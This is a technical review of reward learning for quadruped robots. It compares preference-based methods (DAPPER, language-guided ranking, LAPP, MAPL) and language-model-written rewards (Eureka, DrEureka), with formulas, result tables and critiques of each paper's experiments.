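The first network is the reward model, which learns from the decided queries through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is the discriminability model, which learns from which queries people could and could not decide, and estimates the probability that a person could choose between two policies. The paper calls it a discriminator, but it is unrelated to the one in AMP, which tells a robot from an animal. The printed formula for its loss seems to contain an error. For undecided pairs, it swaps the order of the two policies where a standard classifier would use $1-D$, so it would push the estimate up for both decided and undecided pairs.

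While a new policy trains, its reward is

$$r = (1-\beta)\,R^H + \beta\,R^D$$

where $R^H$ comes from the reward model and $R^D$ is the discriminability model's output, averaged over all the earlier policies. With $\beta = 0.6$, the larger weight is on being easy to compare. DAPPER can afford this because these policies exist to produce useful queries. The policy for the real robot comes from a separate training run at the end.

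DAPPER also uses the discriminability model to choose the older policy for each query, with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$, where $\alpha$ is 0.001. If $D$ is a probability, as the paper describes it, then $e^{\alpha D}$ lies between 1 and 1.001, and the choice is almost uniformly random. Most of the benefit must then come from the bonus $R^D$ and from retraining. The team found that a much larger $\alpha$ produced more decidable queries but slowed learning, because the same easy comparisons kept coming up.

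### What people can tell apart

To find out how different two gaits must be for people to choose between them, Kadokawa's team showed five people the same 105 queries. Each query showed a reference video of the target gait above two candidates. The participants chose the candidate closer to the reference or answered "can't decide", taking about 7 seconds per query. The candidates came from 25 policies that differed only in body height (29 to 61 cm) and body tilt (8 degrees either way).

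The team scored each candidate by its error, the distance from the target:

$$e = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |f_k - f_k^*|$$

Here $f_k$ is one of $n$ measured features, scaled to range from 0 to 1, and $f_k^*$ is its target value. The discriminability of a query is the difference between the two errors. For example, with a target of 45 cm and no tilt, a level robot at 61 cm has an error of $(16/40)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$ and one at 53 cm has an error of 0.14, so a query comparing them has a discriminability of 0.14.

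Participants answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time on the pairs with the most similar errors, and never above a discriminability of 0.4. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of discriminability, and always right above 0.3.

Discriminability measures how easily one gait can be judged better than another, so two gaits can look very different and still be hard to rank. A robot at 37 cm and another at 53 cm are both 8 cm from the 45 cm target, so their discriminability is zero. This may partly explain why a variant of DAPPER that simply pushed policies as far apart as possible learned more slowly, though Kadokawa and colleagues attribute the slower learning to excessive exploration.

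The study tested perception more than preference. Everyone saw the same target on screen and was told to consider only height and tilt, so the results don't show how consistent people are when they have to imagine the ideal gait themselves. Directing people's attention may still be a useful technique. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds it into each query, which directs the person to certain features, and the reward model then learns from the answer using only those features. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ask people which of two pairs has options that are easier to tell apart, then ask for a preference on that pair only.

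### How many queries DAPPER saves

The comparisons with other methods used a simulated annotator, since answering every query by hand would have taken too long. It picks the clip with the smaller error and answers "can't decide" if the discriminability is below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Unlike the participants, it never gives a wrong answer, and at the highest threshold it answers "can't decide" more often than they did.

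Training counted as successful when the error fell below 0.02, which means a body height within about 1.1 cm of the target if the tilt is exactly right. DAPPER needed hundreds of queries, about a tenth as many as two earlier methods, SURF and a single-policy baseline that follows Christiano's method. The ratio is approximate because the team stopped every run at 2,000 queries and counted each failed run as 2,000 queries. At the highest threshold, single-policy training never reached the target. Without the bonus for discriminability, DAPPER needed more than three times as many queries.

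The annotator's threshold helps explain the failures. Two clips with errors below 0.4 can't differ by more than 0.4, so the annotator can't rank them at the highest threshold. A single policy that improves gradually will soon produce only such clips, and the annotator will stop giving rankings while the policy is still far from the target error of 0.02. DAPPER can still get rankings by comparing its newest policy with an older one that failed.

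The task in these tests had two features, height and tilt. Kadokawa's team also tried four features that describe a trot, and then all six. The number of queries rose each time, though DAPPER still learned faster than the other methods. With six features, the single-policy methods produced very few pairs that the annotator could choose between.

In another test, GPT-5 replaced the simulated annotator. It received three still frames from each three-second video and had to estimate the robot's height and tilt in each frame. Because such models seldom answer that they can't decide, the prompt required GPT-5 to run a statistical test and answer "can't decide" if it found no significant difference. The table gives averages over five runs of up to 1,000 queries.

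| | DAPPER | Single-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Queries left undecided | 23.6% | 46.9% |
| Correct answers among the rest | 84.7% | 61.9% |
| Lowest error reached | 0.005 | 0.318 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the baseline learned almost nothing. The same model with the same instructions was much more accurate on DAPPER's pairs, which suggests that label quality depends heavily on the queries. DAPPER also reached its target even though about 15% of the answers were wrong. However, the test covered only posture, which is visible in a still frame. Frames one second apart show little about the timing of a gait that repeats several times a second.

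### The cost in hours

Training a policy from scratch for every ten queries takes 12 to 13 minutes on one graphics card, out of 13 to 14 minutes for the whole round. A run of 300 queries takes 30 rounds, or about 7 hours. At 7 seconds per answer, the person spends only 35 minutes answering, but in 30 sessions of just over a minute each, spread over a working day.

The single-policy baseline can save time by training less between rounds, because it doesn't start from scratch each time. Kadokawa's team cut its training from 300 updates per round to 30, which reduced the total time by about 60%, but the baseline still took about twice as long as DAPPER. With 10 updates per round, it needed so many more rounds that answering queries took most of the time.

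Other teams report similar answering speeds. In *LEMUR* (2026), two people each answered 200 queries about a simulated running robot in under 30 minutes, an average of less than 9 seconds per query. One preferred fast running, and policies trained on that person's answers ran with long, bounding strides. The other preferred calm, low-effort movement, and the resulting policies crouched low. Both people were on the research team, as is common in this field, so they may have been faster and more consistent than a typical user.

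Answering PEBBLE's 1,400 queries at 7 seconds each would take 2.7 hours. Park and colleagues write that 100 or 1,000 queries need only a few minutes of human time, but 1,000 would take nearly two hours at that rate and 50 minutes even at 3 seconds each. In 2017, Christiano's team estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 for human labels, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing.

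### What engineers still chose by hand

In DAPPER, engineers set requirements such as speed and collision avoidance as limits instead of asking people about them. The limits are enforced with the kind of constrained training that Kim's and Huang's teams used. The robot's forward speed must stay within 0.2 m/s of 1 m/s, and it must not drift sideways faster than 0.2 m/s. Its turning must stay within 10 degrees of zero, and its body and legs must not collide with anything. It may break each limit in at most 10 of the 128 time steps in an attempt. The limits reduce the number of queries needed and prevent wild behaviour that would make clips hard to judge.

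Engineers also chose the reward model's inputs, which consist of up to six features: body height, body tilt, the duration of the gait cycle, and the delays between the front left foot's contact with the ground and those of the other three feet. The model can't learn a preference about anything else. If someone keeps rejecting a gait because the feet hit the ground too hard, the model can only fit those rejections using these features. Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that the features may miss smoothness, energy efficiency and style, and that a poor choice of features can limit the policy.

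People comparing videos also can't judge torque, because they can't see it, and better features would not fix this. Christiano's team removed the torque penalties from the simulated tasks for this reason. For a physical robot, an engineer would have to add a torque limit or a hand-written penalty.

In DAPPER's experiments, the engineers knew the target value of every feature, so they could have skipped the queries and used the negative of the annotator's error formula as a hand-written reward. They needed known targets to measure progress, but this means the experiments cover only cases where preference queries aren't needed. The method would be useful to someone who recognizes a good gait but can't give its height in centimetres or the timing of its feet. The team didn't measure how many queries such a person would need to train ANYmal from start to finish, and leaves fuller tests with people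 to future work.

Kadokawa's team used the reward model, with domain randomization, to train a policy for a crawl, with the body level at 30 cm and the legs moving in a trot. A real ANYmal walked with this policy. The team showed this in photographs and videos but gave no figures for speed, stability or how closely the gait matched its target.

### Ranking gaits that a language model proposes

Hundreds of queries are too many for someone who only wants to make the robot look cheerful. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) reduced the human work to ranking four gaits in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*. They did most of the training in advance, using simulation to teach a single policy to follow any setting of five numbers: forward speed, body pitch, and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. The reward for this training was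 a hand-written sum of terms, such as the squared difference between the desired and actual pitch.

The person first describes a behaviour in words, such as "happy". GPT-4, given examples of descriptions paired with settings, proposes four settings that cover a range of interpretations. For "happy" it might suggest trotting and bounding at different speeds and pitches. The robot performs all four and the person ranks them. The program then adjusts the five numbers until the hand-written reward best explains the ranking, again with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the three gait numbers end up as a mixture, the program uses the gait with the largest number. The policy can already follow any setting, so it doesn't need retraining.

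A ranking of four gaits contains six pairwise comparisons. To get more data, the method cuts the recordings into short pieces and assumes that the preference between two gaits holds between any piece of one and any piece of the other. With 80 pieces per recording, the six comparisons become 38,400. But they all come from a single ranking, and four gaits can be ranked in only 24 ways. That is too little information to determine five numbers precisely, so the result depends heavily on how good the proposals are.

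Clark's team tested language-guided preference learning in simulation on five emotions: happy, sad, scared, angry and excited. An expert had chosen the correct setting for each emotion, and a formula ranked the candidates. The average squared error was 0.223 with this method, 0.455 with random candidates, and 0.821 when the language model chose the setting alone. The first figure is 51% lower than the second and 73% lower than the third, although the paper gives these reductions as 53% and 62%. The team tried ranking 4, 8 and 12 candidates, and the advantage over random candidates was largest with 4.

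Eleven people then watched videos of the results and preferred the language-guided version in 75.8% of comparisons. In a second study, five people each described two behaviours of their own, such as "nervous" or "playful", and ranked four candidates for each method that used rankings. They preferred the language-guided result 76.7% of the time. The whole session took about 20 minutes. Both groups also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each gait matched the description.

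| Method | Eleven viewers | Five users |
|---|---|---|
| Language-guided preference learning | 5.46 | 5.5 |
| Ranking random candidates | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| Language model alone | 4.33 | 3.9 |
| Language model, corrected in words | not tested | 4.2 |
| Language model ranks its own candidates | 3.90 | not tested |

Correcting the language model in words helped only slightly. This fits the team's argument that most people can't ask for a pace or a trot because they don't know the difference, but can recognize which they like. The second study covers only ten behaviours, so the percentage could easily have been somewhat higher or lower. The team deployed its policies on Pupper v3, a small quadruped with three joints per leg.

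Clark's method, which uses four ranked gaits, and DAPPER, which uses hundreds of queries, solve different problems. DAPPER fits a reward model and then trains a policy with it, whereas Clark's method selects from a range of movements that engineers built beforehand. If the movement a person wants is outside that range, ranking cannot produce it. Adding more numbers would extend the range, but Clark and colleagues expect this to make both proposing candidates and learning harder. They also mention that people can find the candidates hard to tell apart, and suggest that future versions account for this when generating them.

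A third option is to start from a working reward model and use comparisons only to adjust it. *FLoRA* (2025) leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones on the new preferences. In the paper's test on a real four-legged robot that had already learned to follow a person, the new preferences taught it to stay on the person's right.

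## Reward models trained on a language model's comparisons

Answering a preference query takes a few seconds, but a person has to be available for hundreds of them while the robot trains. A language model can answer instead. Kadokawa's team had GPT-5 compare still frames from videos, but still frames show posture better than movement. A simulator records every speed, height and foot contact as a number, and a language model can compare these numbers directly, as in LAPP and MAPL. LAPP adds a reward learned from the comparisons to a hand-written one, and its policies have run on a real robot. MAPL drops the hand-written reward, and in simulation its policies followed speed commands about as well as policies trained on an expert's reward.

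### Adding a learned reward to a hand-written one

Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LAPP*, trained policies on the sum

$$r = r_E + \beta\, r_p$$

where $r_E$ is a hand-written reward much like the legged_gym one, $r_p$ comes from a learned reward model, and $\beta$ is 1 for walking. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap language model, supplies the comparisons. The prompt describes the task and lists criteria, such as following the commanded speed, keeping the trunk about 0.34 metres up, and taking long, regular steps. Five pairs of recordings follow. Each recording covers 24 time steps, about half a second at the usual 50 steps a second, and consists of numbers such as the trunk's velocity and which feet are on the ground. For each pair, the language model answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they can't be compared.

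The criteria often conflict, and the prompt leaves the language model to decide which ones matter most at the current stage of training. When every robot still falls over, for instance, it can favour one that at least stands up before falling. Because these standards change during training, the team regularly retrains the reward model on recent answers only. They also assume that 15% of the answers are random, so the predicted probability of a preference never exceeds 92.5%. For instructions about rhythm, which a single time step can't show, the reward model takes the last eight time steps as input.

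A full run of 5,000 rounds of policy training cost $2.50 to $3 in language-model fees. With the larger GPT-4o, it would have cost $40 to $50.

### Faster learning, new gaits and a backflip

The team compared LAPP with PPO, trained on the same hand-written reward, and with Eureka, which generated 80 reward functions as code and kept the best. On a simulated Unitree Go2, LAPP learned faster than both on flat ground, stairs and scattered obstacles. On slopes and wavy ground, all three methods converged within 300 rounds, so the extra reward made little difference. On three tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, LAPP succeeded more often than PPO: 99% against 92% at pouring from a kettle, 97% against 91% at passing a ball, and 99% against 96% at turning a cup.

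LAPP had a larger effect on style. At 1.5 m/s, the robot took 4.54 steps a second when the prompt favoured frequent steps and 1.67 when it favoured infrequent ones. With the same instructions, Eureka took 3.06 and 2.38. PPO, which had no such instructions, took 2.78 under a hand-written reward whose air-time term already discouraged short steps. LAPP also came closest to a bounding gait, in which the two front feet land together and then the two rear feet. The team measured this by counting how often the left and right feet differed in ground contact. That formula could serve as a hand-written reward term, like the symmetry term that *Bridge the Gap* edits to change gaits.

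LAPP's most striking result is a backflip in simulation, in which the Go2 jumps, rotates backwards through 360 degrees and lands. The largest rotation averaged 49 degrees with PPO and 53 with Eureka. For all three methods, the team first trained the robot to jump, started some attempts in mid-air, and made the robot lighter during training. For LAPP, they also raised $\beta$ to 50, because some terms of the hand-written backflip reward are large.

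That reward has 13 terms. In its code, two of the rotation terms add ten times as many points for turning backwards as they deduct for turning forwards, which may be one reason why PPO failed. If the robot rocks backwards at 3 rad/s and forwards again at the same speed, one of these terms adds 3 points per time step on the way back and deducts 0.3 on the way forward. The robot therefore averages 1.35 points per time step from that term without ever turning over. The PPO policy did learn to jump and rock its trunk, although Jian and colleagues don't connect this to the reward. They describe the backflip as beyond the reach of hand-written rewards, but they also cite an earlier method that achieved one with a separate hand-written reward for each of five stages.

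The learned reward also had to be designed carefully. When the team trained it on answers from the whole run instead of recent ones, the robot rotated only 40 degrees. With a simpler network that had no access to earlier time steps, the robot rotated 57 degrees. On the kettle task, both variants improved at first and then fell to a 20% success rate, while PPO reached 92% with the hand-written reward alone.

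The team used domain randomization and then ran the policies on a real Go2, which trotted, bounded, and went up and down stairs with 17 cm steps. PPO and Eureka policies, also trained for 2,200 rounds, often stumbled and fell on the stairs. The team doesn't report how many attempts each policy made. Stopping all three at 2,200 rounds also favours the fastest learner, and the others might have caught up with more training. The hardware tests did not include the backflip.

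LAPP gave the team more control over style, but they still had to tune rewards. The hand-written weight on speed tracking rises from 1 on flat ground to 3 on slopes, and the collision penalty rises from 1 to 15. The stairs reward adds a penalty for stumbling. The prompts also change with the terrain. The stairs prompt repeats the instruction to use all four feet, which looks like a correction for an earlier policy that kept one foot in the air.

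### Three rankings in place of one

Chen and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to ask the language model for one overall judgement. If one robot tracks the commanded speed but bounces, and another is steady but slow, the language model can rank them only by deciding how much speed to give up for steadiness. Their method, MAPL, avoids this by collecting separate rankings for velocity tracking, stability and smoothness.

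GPT-5-mini compares pairs of recordings from the current policy, with each recording reduced to six evenly spaced moments. It receives them as numbers, 20 pairs at a time, in three prompts. The velocity prompt contains the trunk's speed and turning rate, the commands, and the foot contacts. The stability prompt contains the trunk's height, vertical speed, and roll and pitch rates. The smoothness prompt contains the total change in joint targets and the number of times a foot slipped or scraped, both already calculated by a program. For each pair, the language model picks the better recording or declares a tie. The program can repeat the question and take the majority answer.

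The rankings train a score model, a small transformer (the type of network that language models use). It has three outputs, called heads, which share most of the network. Each head gives a score $\sigma_i(s)$ to the robot's state $s$, and the Bradley–Terry loss fits it to the rankings for one objective. A weighted sum then combines the scores:

$$\sigma(s) = 1.5\,\sigma_{\text{velocity}}(s) + 1.0\,\sigma_{\text{stability}}(s) + \lambda\,\sigma_{\text{smoothness}}(s)$$

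The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 on flat and wavy ground and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. The reward is the change in this total from one time step to the next:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

PPO trains the policy on this reward alone. The score model is updated 100 times less often than the policy, which reduces calls to the language model.

The main experiments used 500 pairs for each reward model, or 1,500 rankings across the three objectives. In batches of 20, this takes 75 requests, or 225 if the program requests each ranking three times. A person would need nearly three hours to produce as many rankings at the 7 seconds per query in Kadokawa's study.

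### MAPL against an expert's reward

Chen's team trained a simulated Unitree Go2 on flat ground, wavy ground, stairs and obstacles, with five runs of each method. They compared MAPL with a hand-written expert reward based on legged_gym, LAPP without its hand-written part, and reward code that a language model wrote from MAPL's instructions.

On every terrain, MAPL's final tracking score was about equal to the expert reward's or higher. Policies trained with the generated code sometimes learned faster early on but levelled off lower. At commanded forward speeds from 0.4 to 1.0 m/s, MAPL had the smallest speed error on all four terrains. LAPP's learned reward failed to train a useful policy by itself. LAPP wasn't designed to be used that way, but the result suggests that overall rankings of this kind can't replace the hand-written reward.

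MAPL also kept the trunk more level and closer to the target height than the expert reward did. The height comparison favors MAPL, because its stability prompt specifies a target height, whereas the expert reward penalizes vertical movement but has no target height.

In another experiment, the team removed objectives and scored the resulting policies with the expert reward. The experiment used 2,000 pairs and three runs per version. Policies trained for velocity alone scored near zero, and those trained for stability alone did little better. Training for smoothness alone produced some learning but a low final score. Adding either velocity or stability to smoothness helped, while velocity and stability without smoothness failed. Policies trained for all three objectives scored nearly twice as high as those trained for the best two-objective combination.

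Oddly, the objective with the smallest weight was the only one essential to training. The way the team measured success may partly explain this. A robot that stands still moves its joints smoothly and never stumbles, and the expert reward gives it some points because it tracks slow commands tolerably and incurs few penalties. Rewarding smoothness alone may have taught the robot to stand still. Chen and colleagues don't describe how robots trained this way moved.

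The weights are also hard to compare because the three heads may not produce scores on the same scale. A head that learns from consistent rankings spreads its scores further apart. If errors are random, the best-fitting gap between two clips' scores is about 3.9 when the labels are right 98% of the time, but 1.2 when they are right 76% of the time. A weight of 0.1 on smoothness may therefore have more effect than it appears to.

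MAPL performed nearly as well with 500 recordings as with 1,000. Asking for each ranking only once slowed early learning slightly but led to almost the same final result, and asking more than three times brought no benefit.

### How accurately a language model ranks movements

Chen's team checked the language model's rankings of 100 pairs against those implied by the expert reward. They compared overall rankings with the full reward and separate rankings with the corresponding parts of it.

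| How the language model ranked the pairs | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall judgement | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP's prompt, one overall judgement | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three separate judgements | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three prompts, repeated queries (MAPL) | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the overall judgements contained little information. They were also harder to get right, because the language model had to reproduce a balance between objectives that existed only in the expert's weights. Comparing 63% with MAPL's figures therefore exaggerates the improvement in the model's judgement, but it does support not asking for overall judgements. With 100 pairs, the figures in the sixties are too close to rank.

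When one prompt asked for all three judgements, velocity and stability scored 67%. Scores improved when the team introduced separate prompts and repeated queries together. Repetition made little difference to the final policy, so the separate prompts probably account for most of the improvement. Smoothness was easy to judge with either method because a program had already done most of the calculation. Stability remained the hardest to judge, perhaps because it still combines three quantities with no stated weighting.

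Accuracy also depends on the language model. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on judging which of two successive states was closer to the goal in simple grid mazes. GPT-4 was right 98% to 100% of the time, while the small Llama-3 8B was right 54% to 69% of the time. The score models trained on these answers were often more accurate than the answers themselves. In a maze with one locked door, Llama-3 70B ranked 89% of pairs correctly, and the score model trained on its rankings ranked 97% correctly. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many similar states, so MAPL's stability head may also be more accurate than its labels, which were 76% accurate. Systematic mistakes, such as always favouring a trunk that is too high, would not cancel out.

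### Why reward the change in score?

MAPL learned more slowly and ended much lower on every terrain when the team used the score itself as the reward instead of the change in score. Rewarding the change is an idea from Lin and colleagues, who argue that it makes training less sensitive to bad labels. If a language model ranks two states inconsistently, their scores end up close together, and moving from one to the other gives almost no reward. This works well when the language model ranks successive states, as in Lin's experiments. In MAPL, it ranks separate recordings, so an uncertain answer doesn't directly make the reward between neighbouring moments small.

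There is another possible explanation, which Chen and colleagues do not give. It concerns what happens when the robot falls. Comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant. If the score is the reward and an attempt ends after $T$ time steps, a constant $c$ adds

$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

to the return. The amount depends on how long the robot stays up, so the wrong constant can make falling early pay.

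Imitation learning has a similar problem. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that the program implicitly receives a reward of zero after an attempt ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that when every reward is negative, the program tends to end its attempts as soon as possible.

The constant cancels if the reward is the change in score. Writing $\sigma_t$ for $\sigma(s_t)$, the return is

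$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,(\sigma_t - \sigma_{t-1})$$

Every score between the first and the last appears twice, once with the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ and once with $-\gamma^t$. Collecting these gives

$$G = -\sigma_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\sigma_t + \gamma^{T-1}\sigma_T$$

The last term can also be written as an endless series, because $\gamma^{T-1} = (1-\gamma)(\gamma^{T-1} + \gamma^{T} + \gamma^{T+1} + \dots)$. The return is therefore

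$$G = -\sigma_0 + (1-\gamma)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\sigma_t + \sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\sigma_T\right]$$

The policy doesn't control the starting score $\sigma_0$. The rest is a discounted average of the scores, calculated as if a fallen robot kept its last score forever. Training on changes in score therefore ranks policies the same way as training on the scores themselves would if the attempt never ended and a fallen robot stayed frozen.

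For example, suppose two robots start with a score of 0. One keeps walking and scores 2 at every time step. The other also scores 2 until it falls after one second, at the 50th time step, when its last score is −3. With MAPL's discount factor of 0.99, their returns are as follows.

| Reward | Keeps walking | Falls after one second |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 200 | 76 |
| The score, with every score lowered by 5 | −300 | −122 |
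| The change in score, in both cases | 2 | −1.1 |

Lowering every score by 5 changes none of the predicted preferences, but if the score is used as the reward, it makes falling the better choice because falling ends the attempt. Christiano and colleagues rescale rewards to an average of zero, which fixes the offset, but not necessarily at a safe value. A robot that moves worse than average would earn negative rewards and could gain by falling. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* learns an extra reward for the state after an attempt ends. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), this requires additional terminal states in the simulation. Rewarding the change in score requires neither the extra reward nor the additional states.

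MAPL's formula resembles potential-based shaping, but it omits the factor $\gamma$ on the new score. This omission is essential because, with the factor, the scores in an endless attempt would cancel to leave only $-\sigma_0$, which gives the policy nothing to learn from.

The derivation also shows that a robot that keeps its last score forever can gain by ending an attempt at a good moment. For example, it could lunge forward at exactly the commanded speed, crash, and keep an excellent velocity score. This could be why the velocity objective failed by itself, since its prompt contained nothing about height or tilt. It doesn't explain why the velocity and stability objectives also failed together, because a falling robot should get a poor stability score.

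The argument holds only if Chen's team switched off the legged_gym rule that sets negative totals to zero. Otherwise the robot would lose no points when its score dropped, and it could gain points by repeatedly losing its posture and recovering it.

Rewarding the change in score did not help the other two methods, generated code and LAPP's learned reward. With either one, training often stalled early or became unstable. Generated code already has a definite zero point, so there is no arbitrary constant to remove. For LAPP, removing the constant can't fix a score that ranks movements badly.

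### How much reward engineering is left

Chen and colleagues write that MAPL eliminates task-specific reward engineering. They used the same three prompts on all four terrains and did not have to write a formula for good walking. The method also tolerated large changes to the weights on the objectives, as long as velocity and stability were weighted more heavily than smoothness.

But the team still set those weights by hand, and they raised the smoothness weight for stairs and obstacles. The paper lists a single expert reward for all four terrains, so in this experiment the learned reward needed a terrain-specific adjustment that the hand-written one apparently did not.

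The prompts also contain much of what an engineer would otherwise put in a formula. They specify a trunk height of 0.34 metres and weight speed errors three times as heavily as turning errors. They include a preference for a trot, but only once the speed and turning rate are very close to the command, and they rank avoiding stumbles above smooth commands. Someone also had to decide what counts as a stumble and write the code that detects one. Instructions in words are easier to write than a reward function, but they can contain mistakes too. In the velocity prompt, very small errors should be "slightly preferred over perfect tracking", presumably the opposite of what the team meant.

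The main measure of success is the velocity-tracking term of the expert reward, multiplied on uneven ground by the difficulty that the robot has reached. MAPL matched the expert reward on this measure without training on it, which is impressive. However, the expert reward also penalizes torque, joint acceleration and collisions, and this measure doesn't credit a policy for giving up some tracking to reduce them. Engineers can also already express velocity tracking in one line, so, as in DAPPER's experiments, the task didn't really need preferences.

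Chen's team did not test MAPL on a real robot. Good tracking in simulation is weak evidence that a policy will work on hardware. Escontrela's A1, for example, followed commands almost perfectly by vibrating its feet. MAPL's smoothness objective should discourage that behaviour, but the language model receives no torque data, so its rankings can't directly penalize a gait that strains the motors. The LAPP policies that ran on a real Go2 were trained with hand-written penalties on torque and joint acceleration.

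## Reward code written by a language model

A language model can write the reward code itself, instead of comparing movements as in LAPP and MAPL. In the main test on a real quadruped, a method called DrEureka made a Unitree Go1 run faster than an existing human-designed setup did. Most of the extra speed appeared only when the language model also chose the domain randomization. Its reward code alone did about as well as the human-designed reward.

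### Eureka's loop

DrEureka builds on Eureka, the method that LAPP's tests used as a baseline. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, gave GPT-4 a short task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions. The code shows which variables a reward can use, such as joint angles and body velocity. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
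2. PPO trains a policy on each one that runs without errors.
3. A hand-written success score ranks the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its success score and a log of how each term changed during training, and writes improved versions.

After five rounds, Eureka keeps the best of the 80 rewards. The log helps because a success score can show that a reward failed but not which term caused the failure.

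In 2023, Eureka reported outperforming expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Most of the tasks involved robot hands. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to include ties. The comparison also favours Eureka because it uses the same score Eureka used to choose among its rewards. An expert may have had other aims, such as smooth movement, that the score doesn't measure.

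Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. A later system, *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps the five best rewards found so far. It uses separate prompts to have the language model propose new kinds of terms, make small stabilizing changes to the best reward, and combine two good rewards. On a simulated ANYmal, R2E reduced the velocity error to 0.0135, compared with 0.0249 for Eureka and 0.0232 for the benchmark's human-written reward.

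Someone has to write the success score for each of these searches. For ANYmal, it is the negative of the error in speed and turning rate. For the Go1 in DrEureka, it is the speed-tracking term from legged_gym, summed over the attempt. The score can be this simple because it is only used to rank finished policies, not to train them. But flaws it doesn't measure don't lower it, so two robots that run equally fast score the same even if one drags its hip along the floor.

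### A safety instruction in the prompt

A dragging hip is what Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, got when they used plain Eureka to train a Go1 to run at 2 m/s. The winning reward was

$$r = e^{-(v_x-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert - 0.25\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\omega}\rVert$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed, $a_t$ is the policy's output and $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ is the trunk's rate of rotation. The simulated robot ran at 1.83 m/s with its hip and three of its feet dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

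DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the task description. It tells the language model that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, with the trunk level and about 0.34 metres up. The legs should move smoothly and stay away from their joint limits. With this prompt, GPT-4 produced a different reward:

$$r = e^{-|v_x-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5\lVert \mathbf{g}-\mathbf{g}^*\rVert}\; e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert}\; L$$

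Here $h$ is the trunk's height, $\mathbf{g}$ is the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, and $\mathbf{g}^*$ is that direction when the trunk is level. The factor $L$ is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise.

The language model's reward multiplies its terms, whereas most hand-written walking rewards add them. A trunk 10 cm too low reduces the reward by 39% at any speed, and a tilt of 10 degrees reduces it by 58%. The reward can't be negative, so the robot never gains by falling early. The reward has no terms for torque, collisions or foot air time, which the human-designed reward includes.

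The new policy was slower in simulation, at 1.70 m/s. But when both policies were trained without domain randomization, the new one ran at 1.21 m/s on the real robot, while the plain Eureka policy covered no distance.

The "safety" instruction specifies the height, posture and smoothness that an engineer would otherwise write into the reward. GPT-4 turned these into formulas and chose the weights. The team removed the whole instruction at once, so the experiment can't show whether a general request for safe behaviour would have been enough.

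### Choosing the physics to randomize

DrEureka also automates domain randomization. To find ranges that are neither too narrow nor too wide, it first varies one physical property at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which the newly trained policy still succeeds. These tests take little compute because they require no further training.

For the Go1, the test reduced the range for added mass from ±10 kg to ±5 kg, and the range for shifts in the centre of mass from an unrealistic ±10 metres to ±10 cm. The range for friction stayed at 0 to 10, the widest the program tried.

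GPT-4 then receives these workable ranges and chooses narrower ones, giving a reason for each. In one example, it kept added mass between -2 and 2 kg and varied gravity slightly to imitate gentle slopes. It set friction between 0.5 and 5, although Dowdy and Chagas Vaz went no higher than 1.1 for the same robot. The team had GPT-4 produce 16 sets of ranges, trained policies on all of them with the same reward, and tested every policy on the real Go1.

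### Results on the real Go1

The human-designed setup came from an open-source project. Its reward is close to the later version of the legged_gym reward, but with a torque weight ten times larger and added penalties for height and tilt. The table gives average speeds (with standard deviations) on a 5-metre indoor track, and the distance covered. "Workable ranges" are those from DrEureka's test.

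| Reward | Domain randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | None | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full workable ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within workable ranges | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice without workable ranges | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
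| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice within workable ranges, average | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice within workable ranges, best | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

On average, the full method was 0.34 m/s faster than the human design. Replacing only the reward raised the speed from 1.32 to 1.35 m/s, a difference much smaller than the variation between trials. Also replacing the human-designed randomization with GPT-4's added the other 0.31 m/s.

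DrEureka didn't test the human-designed reward with GPT-4's randomization ranges. Those ranges might have helped any reasonable reward, or they might have suited only the generated one, since DrEureka used a policy trained on that reward to find the workable ranges.

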